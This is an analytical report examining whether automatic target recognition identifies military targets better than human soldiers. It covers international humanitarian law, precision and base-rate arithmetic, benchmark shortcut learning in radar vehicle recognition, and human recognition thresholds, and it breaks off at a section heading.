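# Does machine targeting outperform people? The evidence and the limits on verifying it

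## What does it mean to say that a machine targets better than a person?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Engineers have worked on it since the 1970s. Some weapons carry ATR and can attack what it finds without further human intervention, which makes them autonomous weapons. In other cases, ATR supplies data to a decision support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. In both uses, the software does part of the work of identifying objects and people, which soldiers, drone operators and intelligence analysts otherwise do by eye.

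Some governments and scholars argue that machines target better than people, or soon will, and that civilians would be safer if machines did more of it. The argument usually starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Mistaking a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly unit for an enemy target is called misidentification. If software made this mistake less often than soldiers do, that would be a serious reason to use it. But people in this debate use "better" to mean several different things, and they often cite evidence for one as support for another.

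### From sensor image to label

Radar is a good place to see how ATR works because much of the research is public. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes, by day or night and in nearly all weather. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design for recognising targets in such images to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, which proposed it in 1993.

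The design has three stages. Prescreening runs quickly over a large scene and drops the ground that obviously holds no target. A common method compares each point of the image with the brightness of its surroundings and flags the points that stand out by more than a certain margin. The margin rises and falls with the background, so that trees and rocks set off false alarms at a roughly constant rate whether the terrain is busy or bare. Discrimination then examines the flagged patches more closely and discards those that come from natural clutter. Classification takes whatever is left, measures features such as the outline or the pattern of strong reflections, and assigns a class, sometimes down to the model: Zhou and colleagues give the example of separating a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. (Researchers now mostly use "detection" for prescreening and discrimination together.)

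Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If prescreening drops a tank, the classifier never receives it. The classifier will also label any boulder that discrimination fails to reject as a type of vehicle, unless the designers included a "none of these" option.

For decades, fielded weapons classified targets by matching. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the software compares a target's signature with a library of stored templates, and the signature either matches or does not. Such software identified tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. The study reported that machine learning for automatic target recognition had not yet gone beyond experimental research. Developers now train neural networks on thousands of labelled images.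 Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, so nobody has to specify what a tank looks like. This is now the dominant approach in published work on radar recognition.

The network's last step usually produces one number per class, scaled so that the numbers add up to 1. A vehicle might be scored 0.82 launcher, 0.15 truck and 0.03 bus. Developers commonly use the highest number as the confidence score, and they or the operators choose a threshold below which the system makes no report. Raising the threshold reduces the number of trucks reported as launchers but makes the system miss more real launchers. The score reflects how the image compares with the training images, so 0.82 can be read as an 82% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only after someone has checked such scores against what the vehicles actually were.

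Labelling is also an early step towards a strike. Identification is followed by tracking, prioritisation, selection, engagement (the attack itself) and battle damage assessment, which is the military's own estimate of what it hit and with what effect. A few systems can run the whole sequence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the example of the Phalanx in his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. The Phalanx is a US naval gun that can search for a threat, evaluate it, fire and assess the kill without help.

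In 2017 SIPRI counted at least 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, automatic target recognition served as a decision aid and a person decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, ground installations or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The count is nearly a decade old, but it shows that people and software share the job in different proportions. A claim that a machine is more accurate than an unaided soldier may therefore refer to the software alone or to the software plus the person who approves its output.

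### Three claims that travel together

The claim that a machine targets better than a person can mean any of three things. The recognition claim is that, given the same sensor data, the machine labels objects correctly more often than a person does. The lawful-target claim is that the machine more accurately identifies the people and things that the law allows an armed force to attack. The harm claim is that fewer civilians are killed or injured when forces use the machine than when they do not. Most of the public argument is about the harm claim.

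*Beyond the Ban*, by the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller, uses a scenario that shows why labelling an object correctly may not settle whether it is a lawful target. An attacker spots a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked in an area where enemy forces operate. To leave it alone, the attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, a truck and not a tank, civilian and not military, and loaded with building supplies and not, say, ammunition. Telling a truck from a tank is object recognition. Telling a civilian truck from a military one may be too, if armies mark their trucks and do not use civilian ones. Under IHL, however, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, and this case turns on use, which depends on the load. The load may be hidden under a tarpaulin, and even a classifier that never confuses a truck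 with anything else cannot identify the cargo unless some of it is visible.

People are harder to identify as lawful targets than trucks, but a combatant in uniform generally is one, and Heller is right in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that spotting a uniform is a recognition task. Heller makes the same point about surrender, which legally depends on outward acts such as raising hands or showing a white flag. A soldier who privately means to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. In these cases, better recognition would improve compliance with the law.

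Lawful targets are harder to identify when fighters wear ordinary clothes. A civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only while that participation lasts. Some forms of participation, such as firing at the enemy, are easy to see. Delivering ammunition to soldiers on the front line also counts, but a man carrying a sack of ammunition can look identical to one carrying a sack of food. He may also go from lawful target to protected civilian within a day without changing clothes. His status depends on the law and on his conduct, and a sensor can record that conduct only when it leaves a visible trace.

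Another of Trabucco and Heller's scenarios comes from an incident in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group cutting grass in an area where Americans had been attacked. They mistook the metal sickles for guns, and they took the group for men because nobody wore a headscarf (the women and girls were using theirs to carry the grass). They also inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old. Software that labelled the sickles correctly would have removed one of these errors, possibly a decisive one. But a better classifier would not have prevented the soldiers from inferring hostile intent from the earlier attacks, because that was not a labelling error.

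The claim that machine targeting reduces harm needs still more evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force strikes a wrong target in 10 of every 100 attacks. New software halves that rate to 5 in 100, but generates targets so quickly that the force now makes 300 attacks in the time it used to make 100. Wrong strikes rise from 10 to 15, even though the software is more accurate than the people it replaced. Civilians also die near correctly identified targets, and how many depends on the size of the warhead, the time of day and how much incidental loss the commander accepts.

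It works in the other direction too. A mine that deactivates itself when its military purpose ends can spare civilians without recognising anything.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Arkin's version is among the best known, and he hedges it more than people who cite him tend to. He argues from human frailty. Soldiers seek revenge after heavy losses, dehumanise the enemy, receive unclear orders, and are often young and poorly trained, and war puts them in conditions that no human being was built for. He then gives six reasons why robots might do better:

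- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain.
- Its sensors may eventually outdo human senses on the battlefield.
- It can do without fear and anger.
- It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit an expected story, which he connects with the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine more information from more sources before firing.
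- In a mixed team it could record and report violations by the people beside it.

Only some of these advantages affect recognition, namely sensors, resistance to scenario fulfilment and the combining of sources. Freedom from self-preservation comes from having nobody on board, so a remotely piloted drone with a human crew already has it. Reporting violations would help by influencing how people behave, even if the robot carried no weapon.

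A larger gap in the argument from frailty is that it shows the human standard is low but not that a machine meets it. Arkin more or less grants this. He claims only that if robots can come to follow the law better than soldiers, using them would save lives and might even be a moral duty. He thinks robots can reach that standard, "but not soon and not easily", and in narrow situations within wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency. He calls target discrimination in the field and the recognition of people who are hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, capture or surrender) profound unsolved problems. He opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium.

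The United States has made a less conditional case at the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways these technologies could reduce risks to civilians: weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves, greater awareness of civilians on the battlefield, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated target identification and engagement, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. In a 2019 working paper, the United States said the technologies "could strengthen" the implementation of IHL. Its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) again lists automated target identification, as a way "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy".

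The 2018 paper's examples of automated identification are mostly guided munitions. For instance, the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That is good evidence that guidance helps a weapon hit what a person has chosen, and it supports part of the harm claim, since fewer and smaller bombs can destroy the same target. But it isn't evidence that machines choose targets better than people. (In military usage, "precision" usually means closeness to the aim point. It has a different meaning in statistics, which comes up below.) The United States acknowledges that commanders may in good faith misidentify civilians as combatants, especially when armed groups hide among them, and it suggests that AI analysis of surveillance video could help. It gives no measured recognition accuracy for either the software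 or people.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller acknowledge more openly than most participants in the debate that systematic comparison of machines and soldiers on compliance with IHL is "completely absent". They propose a research programme to supply it: break each legal rule into cognitive tasks, assess machines and soldiers on each task now, project how each might improve, and identify the situations in which one or the other should do better. They expect autonomous weapons to eventually outperform soldiers in at least some combat situations. A year or so later, Heller makes the stronger claim that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have or will. He bases this mainly on a large psychological literature on human error, plus rapid progress in sensors and AI, but still lacks the comparison that *Beyond the Ban* called for.

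The roboticist Noel Sharkey is the best-known technical sceptic. Sharkey (2012), quoted in Trabucco and Heller, gives three reasons to doubt that robots can satisfy the principle of distinction. Their sensors could detect that something is a human but not much else. The law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. And the battlefield awareness and common sense needed to apply the principle may be computationally intractable.

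The objection about sensors fits the robot sentries of the time, which SIPRI found in 2017 could recognise a human but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Deep learning has since changed image recognition a great deal. What machines can do with common sense is also changing, and calling that problem "intractable" looks less safe than it did. None of this affects the objection about definitions. IHL mostly defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and then makes protection depend on conduct, so better sensors do not make "civilian" a visual category.

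Human Rights Watch (2012) makes a related objection, that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding intentions. It gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human would understand the scene, it argues, while a machine might register only one person running and two people with weapons. Heller replies that the legal test mostly concerns acts, not states of mind, that the real issue is whether the guns are toys, and that a machine might be as good as a soldier at recognising this and at understanding what the mother shouts. He has a point about the law, but his reply assumes a sensor close enough to identify a toy gun and pick up a voice, which a drone some kilometres away may not have. He also notes that enemies who pose as civilians fool people too, and that there is no obvious way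 to compare people and machines on this, which leaves open whether a machine would do better.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with IHL, also objects on other grounds. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that generalised target profiles trigger these weapons' strikes, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike. This would be true even of a weapon with an excellent classifier. The ICRC also contests the harm claim directly, arguing that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. As one reason, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters in August 2026 that forces were already using autonomous weapons in broader environments and that this raised the danger to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).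 This is an empirical claim about outcomes, like the American one, and needs the same kind of evidence.

The two sides agree on more than they advertise. In a working paper for the last session of the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Trabucco and Heller endorse a similar restriction for cases that software cannot handle, under which a weapon could attack on its own only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. They think this would "essentially guarantee" compliance with the principle of distinction. It would not quite guarantee it, because a weapon that may attack only tanks can still mistake a tractor for a tank. But when an object's military character is visible, recognizing it correctly is most of what a machine needs to do to select a lawful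 target, and both sides seem to accept that. They still disagree about people and about ordinary objects that become targets through use.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Even the recognition claim, the simplest of the three, is hard to state in one number. Suppose a surveillance aircraft photographs 10,000 vehicles, and 100 of them are missile launchers. The base rate, the share of all observed objects that are targets, is 1%. ATR software then sorts the vehicles. Its recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 90%, so it reports 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports as targets, is 5%, so it also reports 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles as launchers. The operator receives 585 reports, of which 90 are correct. Precision, the share of reported targets that are real, is therefore 90 divided by 585, or about 15%.

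In a place where 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software finds 4,500 of them and wrongly reports 250 of the others as launchers. Its precision is now about 95%.

| | 100 launchers in 10,000 vehicles | 5,000 launchers in 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 50% |
| Launchers found (recall 90%) | 90 | 4,500 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 500 |
| False reports (false positive rate 5%) | 495 | 250 |
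| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| All vehicles labelled correctly | 95% | 92.5% |

If r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When targets are rare, the term with f, the false positive rate, is much larger than the rest. In the 1% case, perfect recall would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. To reach 90% precision, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Targets are normally rare wherever civilians live and drive, which is also where something falsely reported as a target is most likely to have a family in it.

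The bottom row of the table shows accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues, like most of the field, define as correct labels of both kinds divided by all labels. Accuracy is slightly higher in the case where five reports in six are wrong, because most of the correct labels come from the 9,405 ordinary vehicles that the software correctly passes over. A program that always answered "not a launcher" would score 99% on the same 10,000 vehicles without finding any launchers.

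Confidence scores have the same problem. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 95% of the reports it scores at 0.95 should be correct. Suppose the developers tested the launcher software where half the vehicles were launchers, found that 95% of its reports were right, and had it attach that figure to every report. The software would be well calibrated in that setting, but in the region with 100 launchers it would attach the same 95% to reports that are right 15% of the time. Only the mix of traffic would have changed, not the software's error rates, and an operator who relied on the score would have no warning that the reports had become less reliable.

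The same calculation applies to people. Suppose a human analyst in the 1% case has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. The analyst finds 70 launchers and wrongly reports 99 other vehicles, for a precision of 41%. The machine finds 20 more launchers but produces 396 more false reports. A commander who fears the launchers might say the machine targets better, while the people in the other vehicles would choose the analyst. The machine would clearly win a comparison that reported only recall and clearly lose one that reported only precision.

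Real figures in this debate seldom come with enough detail to calculate what share of a system's reports are right. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a commercial scanner that looks for weapons on people who pass through a doorway, and credit it with nearly 95% accuracy in identifying the type of weapon. In a later article, Heller describes the same figure as a "certainty", which would make it closer to a confidence score. Neither version gives the rate at which the scanner reports weapons on people who have none, which was the rate that mattered for the girls with the sickles. The 90% accuracy that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters, raises the same problem. The phrase "90% accurate" could describe the launcher software in either column of the table, so nobody can tell from it whether most of a system's reports are right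 without also knowing the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate.

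## What do high scores on public recognition benchmarks measure?

Most published accuracy figures for target recognition come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images, with one part for training a network and another for testing it. Researchers can easily compare networks because everyone uses the same images, but it is much harder to tell how well a network that scores 99% would do on images outside the set. That depends on how much the test images differ from the training images, and on what else in the picture, apart from the target, could have revealed the answer.

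### Ten vehicles on flat grass

The most used benchmark in radar recognition is MSTAR, and interpreting its scores requires some idea of what a radar image looks like. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) records the echoes of its pulses from many positions as it moves and combines them into a picture. Most recognition work keeps only the strength of the echo at each point, which gives a grainy greyscale image. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach. The speckled echo of the soil and vegetation around it is called clutter. The bright points shift when the radar views the same vehicle from another side or height, so researchers record the azimuth (the side from which the radar looks) and the depression angle (how steeply it looks down).

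The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced the MSTAR dataset in 1995 and 1996. Its standard version covers ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train models on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test them on 3,203 taken at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a larger dataset, reports that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

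The two-degree difference is small, and the training and test images differ little in other ways. In both, the vehicle sits in the centre of the image on flat grass. Only two of the ten vehicle types come in more than one variant. The T-62 tank has the same serial number in the training and test images, so both show the same individual tank. A network that scores 99% on such images may recognise T-62s in general, or it may recognise only this T-62, on this grass, from roughly this height.

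### Recognition with the vehicle removed

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the object itself. The ground around a vehicle is a shortcut if each type of vehicle stands on slightly different ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests for such shortcuts by blanking out parts of the images. It is a preprint by a single author. Its code is public, and Shaya ran every experiment three times from different random starting points.

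Shaya first blanked out a square in the middle of each MSTAR image, keeping it the same size in every image so that it could not reveal the size of the vehicle. The largest square tested covered 96 by 96 pixels of an image 128 pixels wide, which left a 16-pixel frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shrinking the square to 64 pixels barely changed the result, so the useful information was not just in the ground right beside the vehicle.

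When Shaya did the reverse and showed only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle, accuracy was 98.5%. Either part of the image alone is enough for a high score, so we can't conclude that the background supplies 73 of the 99 points. The experiment doesn't show which part a network uses when it has both.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, had already looked at that with a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players by what each one adds. Here the players are three regions of the image: clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S). Write v for the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and noise fills the rest. Then

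clutter's contribution = 1/3 × [v(C) − v(nothing)] + 1/6 × [v(C,T) − v(T)] + 1/6 × [v(C,S) − v(S)] + 1/3 × [v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to whatever is already visible, and the weights average over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the 50% share also had the best test accuracy, 98.2%, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would have chosen the one that depended most on the ground. (High scores don't require this: the network with the lowest share still reached 97.2%.)

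It is unclear exactly why the ground helps identify the vehicle, because the details of how MSTAR was collected are not public. Li and colleagues note that even flat grassland varies in the height, density and water content of its vegetation, all of which affect the radar echo. They also found that the brightness of each vehicle relative to its surroundings was much the same in training and test images. When they randomly varied the brightness of the clutter, it contributed less to the classification, but the larger networks still used its texture.

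Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. They also warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Belloni and colleagues later took a trained network that scored 98% and removed the clutter from its test images. Its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the target masked. Part of that drop may have occurred because the masked images were unlike any in the training set. Shaya reduces this problem by training on masked images too.

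Besides backgrounds, a model may rely on traces of how the images were collected or processed. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, adapted a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in words. It identified the MSTAR vehicles with up to 98% accuracy. Most of its errors were confusions between the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The team had used a separate software tool to convert the image files for only those two vehicles, and both sets of images came from an earlier collection at a different site. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model had learned traces of the file compression or of the site. Networks trained on medical scans have learned similar cues.

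There is also evidence that a network can do fairly well on MSTAR without relying on the grass. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues, from a French engineering company and the French defence ministry, trained networks entirely on simulated radar images. They made the images from online 3D models of the ten vehicles and varied the simulated ground at random. These networks reached almost 88% on the real test images. Because the random ground contained no information about vehicle type, that score must come almost entirely from the vehicle and its shadow. It may even underestimate how well a network can identify the vehicle alone, since simulated echoes differ from real ones.

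### What happens in a new scene

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR largely because MSTAR had become too easy and its backgrounds were too closely tied to its targets. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 models of civilian vehicles, including cars, vans, buses, trucks and special vehicles, in five kinds of terrain: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. The set has 194,324 images, but each is provided in two coordinate systems, so only about 97,000 are distinct.

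More variety did not remove the shortcut. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network still identified the correct vehicle model out of 40 in 63% of the standard test images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Vehicles in this set are off-centre, so the position of the blanked square might have been a clue, but a network that Shaya gave only that position scored 5%.

ATRNet-STAR's standard split probably raises scores. It randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, so every terrain appears in both sets. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and that a random split puts them in both sets, which applies here.

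The benchmark also has a harder split, in which networks train on the two open terrains, sandstone and bare soil, and the city, factory and woodland appear only in the test set.

| What the network sees | MSTAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
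| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network was 97% accurate on images Shaya had held back from the training terrains, but 23% accurate on the new terrains. Hiding most of the background raised the second figure to 31%, so the background that helped the network on familiar terrain was hurting it on new terrain.

Hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points of accuracy lost between the old terrains and the new. The background may account for more of the loss than that, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so roughly two-thirds of the "vehicle only" picture was still ground. But even a network that ignored the ground perfectly would still have to handle changes in the vehicle's own echo. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows over vehicles, and how echoes from nearby trees overlap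 with those from the vehicles.

The official results make it unlikely that Shaya's drop is specific to one network. Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods. The best of them reached about 96% on the standard split, but on new scenes the ten ranged from 13% to 34%. In the woodland, several that had done well on the standard split scored below 5%. The design from *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which is built to separate the vehicle from clutter, did best on new scenes but was still wrong about two times in three. That paper had estimated that clutter accounted for up to 56% of recognition in competing networks.

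Another hope was that training on more radar data would make networks rely less on the background. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya adapted SARATR-X to both benchmarks and found that it matched the ordinary network on whole images but scored 4 to 6 points higher when only the background was visible. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests, but has not tested, that filling in hidden patches teaches a network a lot about terrain. The result shows more directly that SARATR-X can extract more information from the background when nothing else is visible. On new scenes it scored 17%, and 26% with the background mostly hidden, a gain about as large as the ordinary network's. SARATR-X therefore did not solve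 the problem with new scenes, but the claim that it relies more on the background is based on one model and one way of adapting it.

### New angles and unknown vehicles

MSTAR's training and test images differ by only 2° in depression angle, far less than the angle can change as an aircraft flies closer. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) to measure how much larger gaps reduce accuracy. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle, whether they came from one angle or several, so the amount of data could not explain differences in accuracy.

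Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Training on more angles did not help, since each then had fewer images. Accuracy also varied widely between pairs of angles with the same gap. A network trained at 30° and tested at 45° got 71% right, but one trained at 45° and tested at 60° got only 42% right.

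The small training sets could explain these results, as Shaya acknowledges. In the official tests, which used more than twice as many training images, all taken at 15°, the best network scored 63% at 30°, 45% at 45° and 21% at 60°, compared with 55%, 41% and 22% in Shaya's tests. More data seems to have helped at 30° and 45° but not at 60°. Viewing the vehicle from a different side lowered scores at least as much. Networks trained only on images from a 60° range of azimuths scored at most 29% on the other azimuths. Some changes lowered scores much less. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different radar frequency, the best network still scored 89%.

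Armed forces may have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle models at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten only at 15°. Tested at 60°, the network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time, worse than the 22% it had achieved when no vehicle model had training images at 60°. It assigned nearly 90% of the images of the ten to one of the other 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. The network had apparently learned to classify anything seen from 60° as one of the 30.

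The network correctly identified the thirty well-covered vehicles 69% of the time, so an operator who checked it only on those would have had little reason to suspect the gap. Shaya calls the errors "confident" identifications. But the results count only the labels the network chose, not its confidence scores, so they don't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught some of the errors.

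The ten vehicles in this experiment were at least familiar from one angle. A vehicle with no training images is a harder case because an ordinary classifier has to assign every input to one of its trained classes, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. Open-set recognition aims to fix this by training systems to reject inputs from unknown classes as well as classify known ones. One method compares the network's internal response to an image with its typical responses to known classes, and rejects the image if the difference is too large. According to the survey, this method rejects many unknown and misleading images, but open-set recognition is difficult in general because the range of possible unknowns is enormous. For known vehicles seen from unfamiliar angles, Shaya proposes a simpler remedy. The angle of every radar image is recorded, so software could compare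 it with the closest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Photographs and drone footage

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 general vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, on 10,738 satellite and aerial photographs of military sites in 24 countries. Such photographs are easier to read than radar images, but the models had no special training for the task. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average score, 71%. It did better at recognising whole scenes, scoring 82% when asked whether an image showed, for example, a port, an airport or a launch site, and 88% on finer distinctions between types of site. The models were clearly weaker at locating a described object in the picture, which a targeting system would have to do. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and such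 scores go out of date quickly.

Most of the questions are multiple choice, so their difficulty depends partly on the wrong answers offered. Lai and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how closely they matched the image, then removed the worst matches, along with the best ones because they might be too confusing. This makes the exam questions fairer, but it removes the wrong answers that look most like the right one, which matter most for misidentification. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference answers for experts to correct and was also one of the models tested.

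The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on newly collected drone and ground-level military footage, some of which shows small or partly hidden objects. Unlike the radar benchmarks, the footage includes people as well as vehicles. But to use detectors trained on civilian data, the study merged cars, buses, military trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class, so a detector gets full credit for labeling both a school bus and a tank "vehicle". "Person" is also a single class, so a good score on it doesn't measure whether a detector can identify combatants.

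### How close the benchmarks come to targeting

A classification benchmark tests only the last of the three stages of target recognition. Someone has already found the vehicle and cropped the picture around it, so the network never has to search a landscape or reject other objects, such as boulders. Every test image therefore shows a vehicle from the list. Without non-targets in the test, researchers can't calculate a false positive rate, and so can't work out precision where targets are rare. Liu and colleagues separately tested networks that had to find the vehicles as well as name them. On a measure that combines missed vehicles with false reports, the best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 out of 100 on new scenes.

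A further limit is that all 40 vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are civilian. They are reasonable stand-ins for studying how a change of angle or terrain affects radar recognition in general, but they can't show how often a network mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The best network scored 85% on a version from Liu and colleagues that adds MSTAR's ten military vehicles to the 40. However, an American aircraft recorded the military vehicles in the 1990s at a resolution of 30 centimetres, and a Chinese drone recorded the civilian ones three decades later at about 13 centimetres. A network could separate the two groups by image quality without learning anything about what makes a vehicle military.

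The ATRNet-STAR team also collected its data in easy conditions, with nobody hiding the vehicles or shooting at the drone. The drone flew at 120 to 400 metres, mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, and the team had parked the vehicles at a set distance from one another.

These scores also do not show whether machines beat people, because the studies compare networks with one another. Ramirez and colleagues write that a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in radar images, but they do not measure an analyst's accuracy. Without a human score on the same images, both 99% on MSTAR and 23% on new scenes could be far above human performance or roughly equal to it.

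Benchmark builders have a good reply to much of this criticism. Without shared data, every team tests on its own images and nobody can compare the results. Even with MSTAR, comparison has been a problem, because Liu and colleagues count more than 50 different experimental set-ups. It is also unfair to blame the builders for the headline figure of 99%, since MSTAR has had harder tests since the 1990s and researchers still use them. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, trains on three of its vehicle types at 17° and tests at up to 45°. Liu and colleagues, who are benchmark builders themselves, write that MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved. They spent nearly two years and employed 14 people to label images so that others could test for changes of scene, angle and sensor. The collapse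 on new scenes is known because they published a split that exposes it. Zhou and colleagues also call for fairer and more comprehensive benchmarks.

Better reporting would take little extra work, since Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only controls need just two more training runs. To find systematic errors, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses vision-language models to group a classifier's mistakes on several sets of military vehicle images by what the images have in common. An average over all images can hide such errors, for example when a network fails mainly on vehicles under trees. Both methods can find only the weaknesses that show up in the images researchers have. To learn how often software misclassifies a farmer's truck as a military one, someone would have to collect images of both with the same sensor in the same places, which the public datasets that dominate radar research don't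 include.

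## How often do human analysts and operators misidentify targets?

Since the 1950s, armed forces have tested how well people recognise vehicles through sights and sensors, mostly to decide what equipment and training they needed. The researchers knew the right answers, but the tests took place outside combat. Armed forces have also investigated some real attacks in which soldiers hit the wrong people. These investigations usually begin only after somebody suspects a mistake.

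### How much detail an observer needs

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, tried to work out how sharp an image must be before an observer can tell what it shows. He compared military targets with patterns of light and dark bars. One light bar plus one dark bar makes a cycle, and the more cycles an observer could make out across the width of a target, the more detail the image held. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the thresholds at which Johnson's observers succeeded half the time:

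| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles across the target |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military significance is there | 1.0 |
| Orientation | Which way it points | 1.4 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 |
| Identification | Which member of the class it is | 6.4 |

A digital image needs at least two pixels per cycle, so the threshold for identification is about 13 pixels across the target.

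Johnson and a colleague later added a curve for images above or below the threshold. If N is the number of cycles across the target and N50 is the threshold for the task, the chance of success with unlimited time is

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

A pilot who sees a tank with 4 cycles across it has a 50% chance of recognising it as a tank but only about a 19% chance of identifying the model. Halving the distance doubles the cycles to 8, which raises the chance of recognition to 94% and of identification to 69%. Over a wide range of distances, a crew will usually recognise a tank correctly but often be wrong about whose it is.

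These figures are averages, and individual observers differ a lot. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and numbers in which individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. They found that later models added background, viewing angle and image noise but mostly left out the differences between people. Johnson's table also doesn't cover telling a fighter from a civilian.

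### Soldiers tested on vehicles

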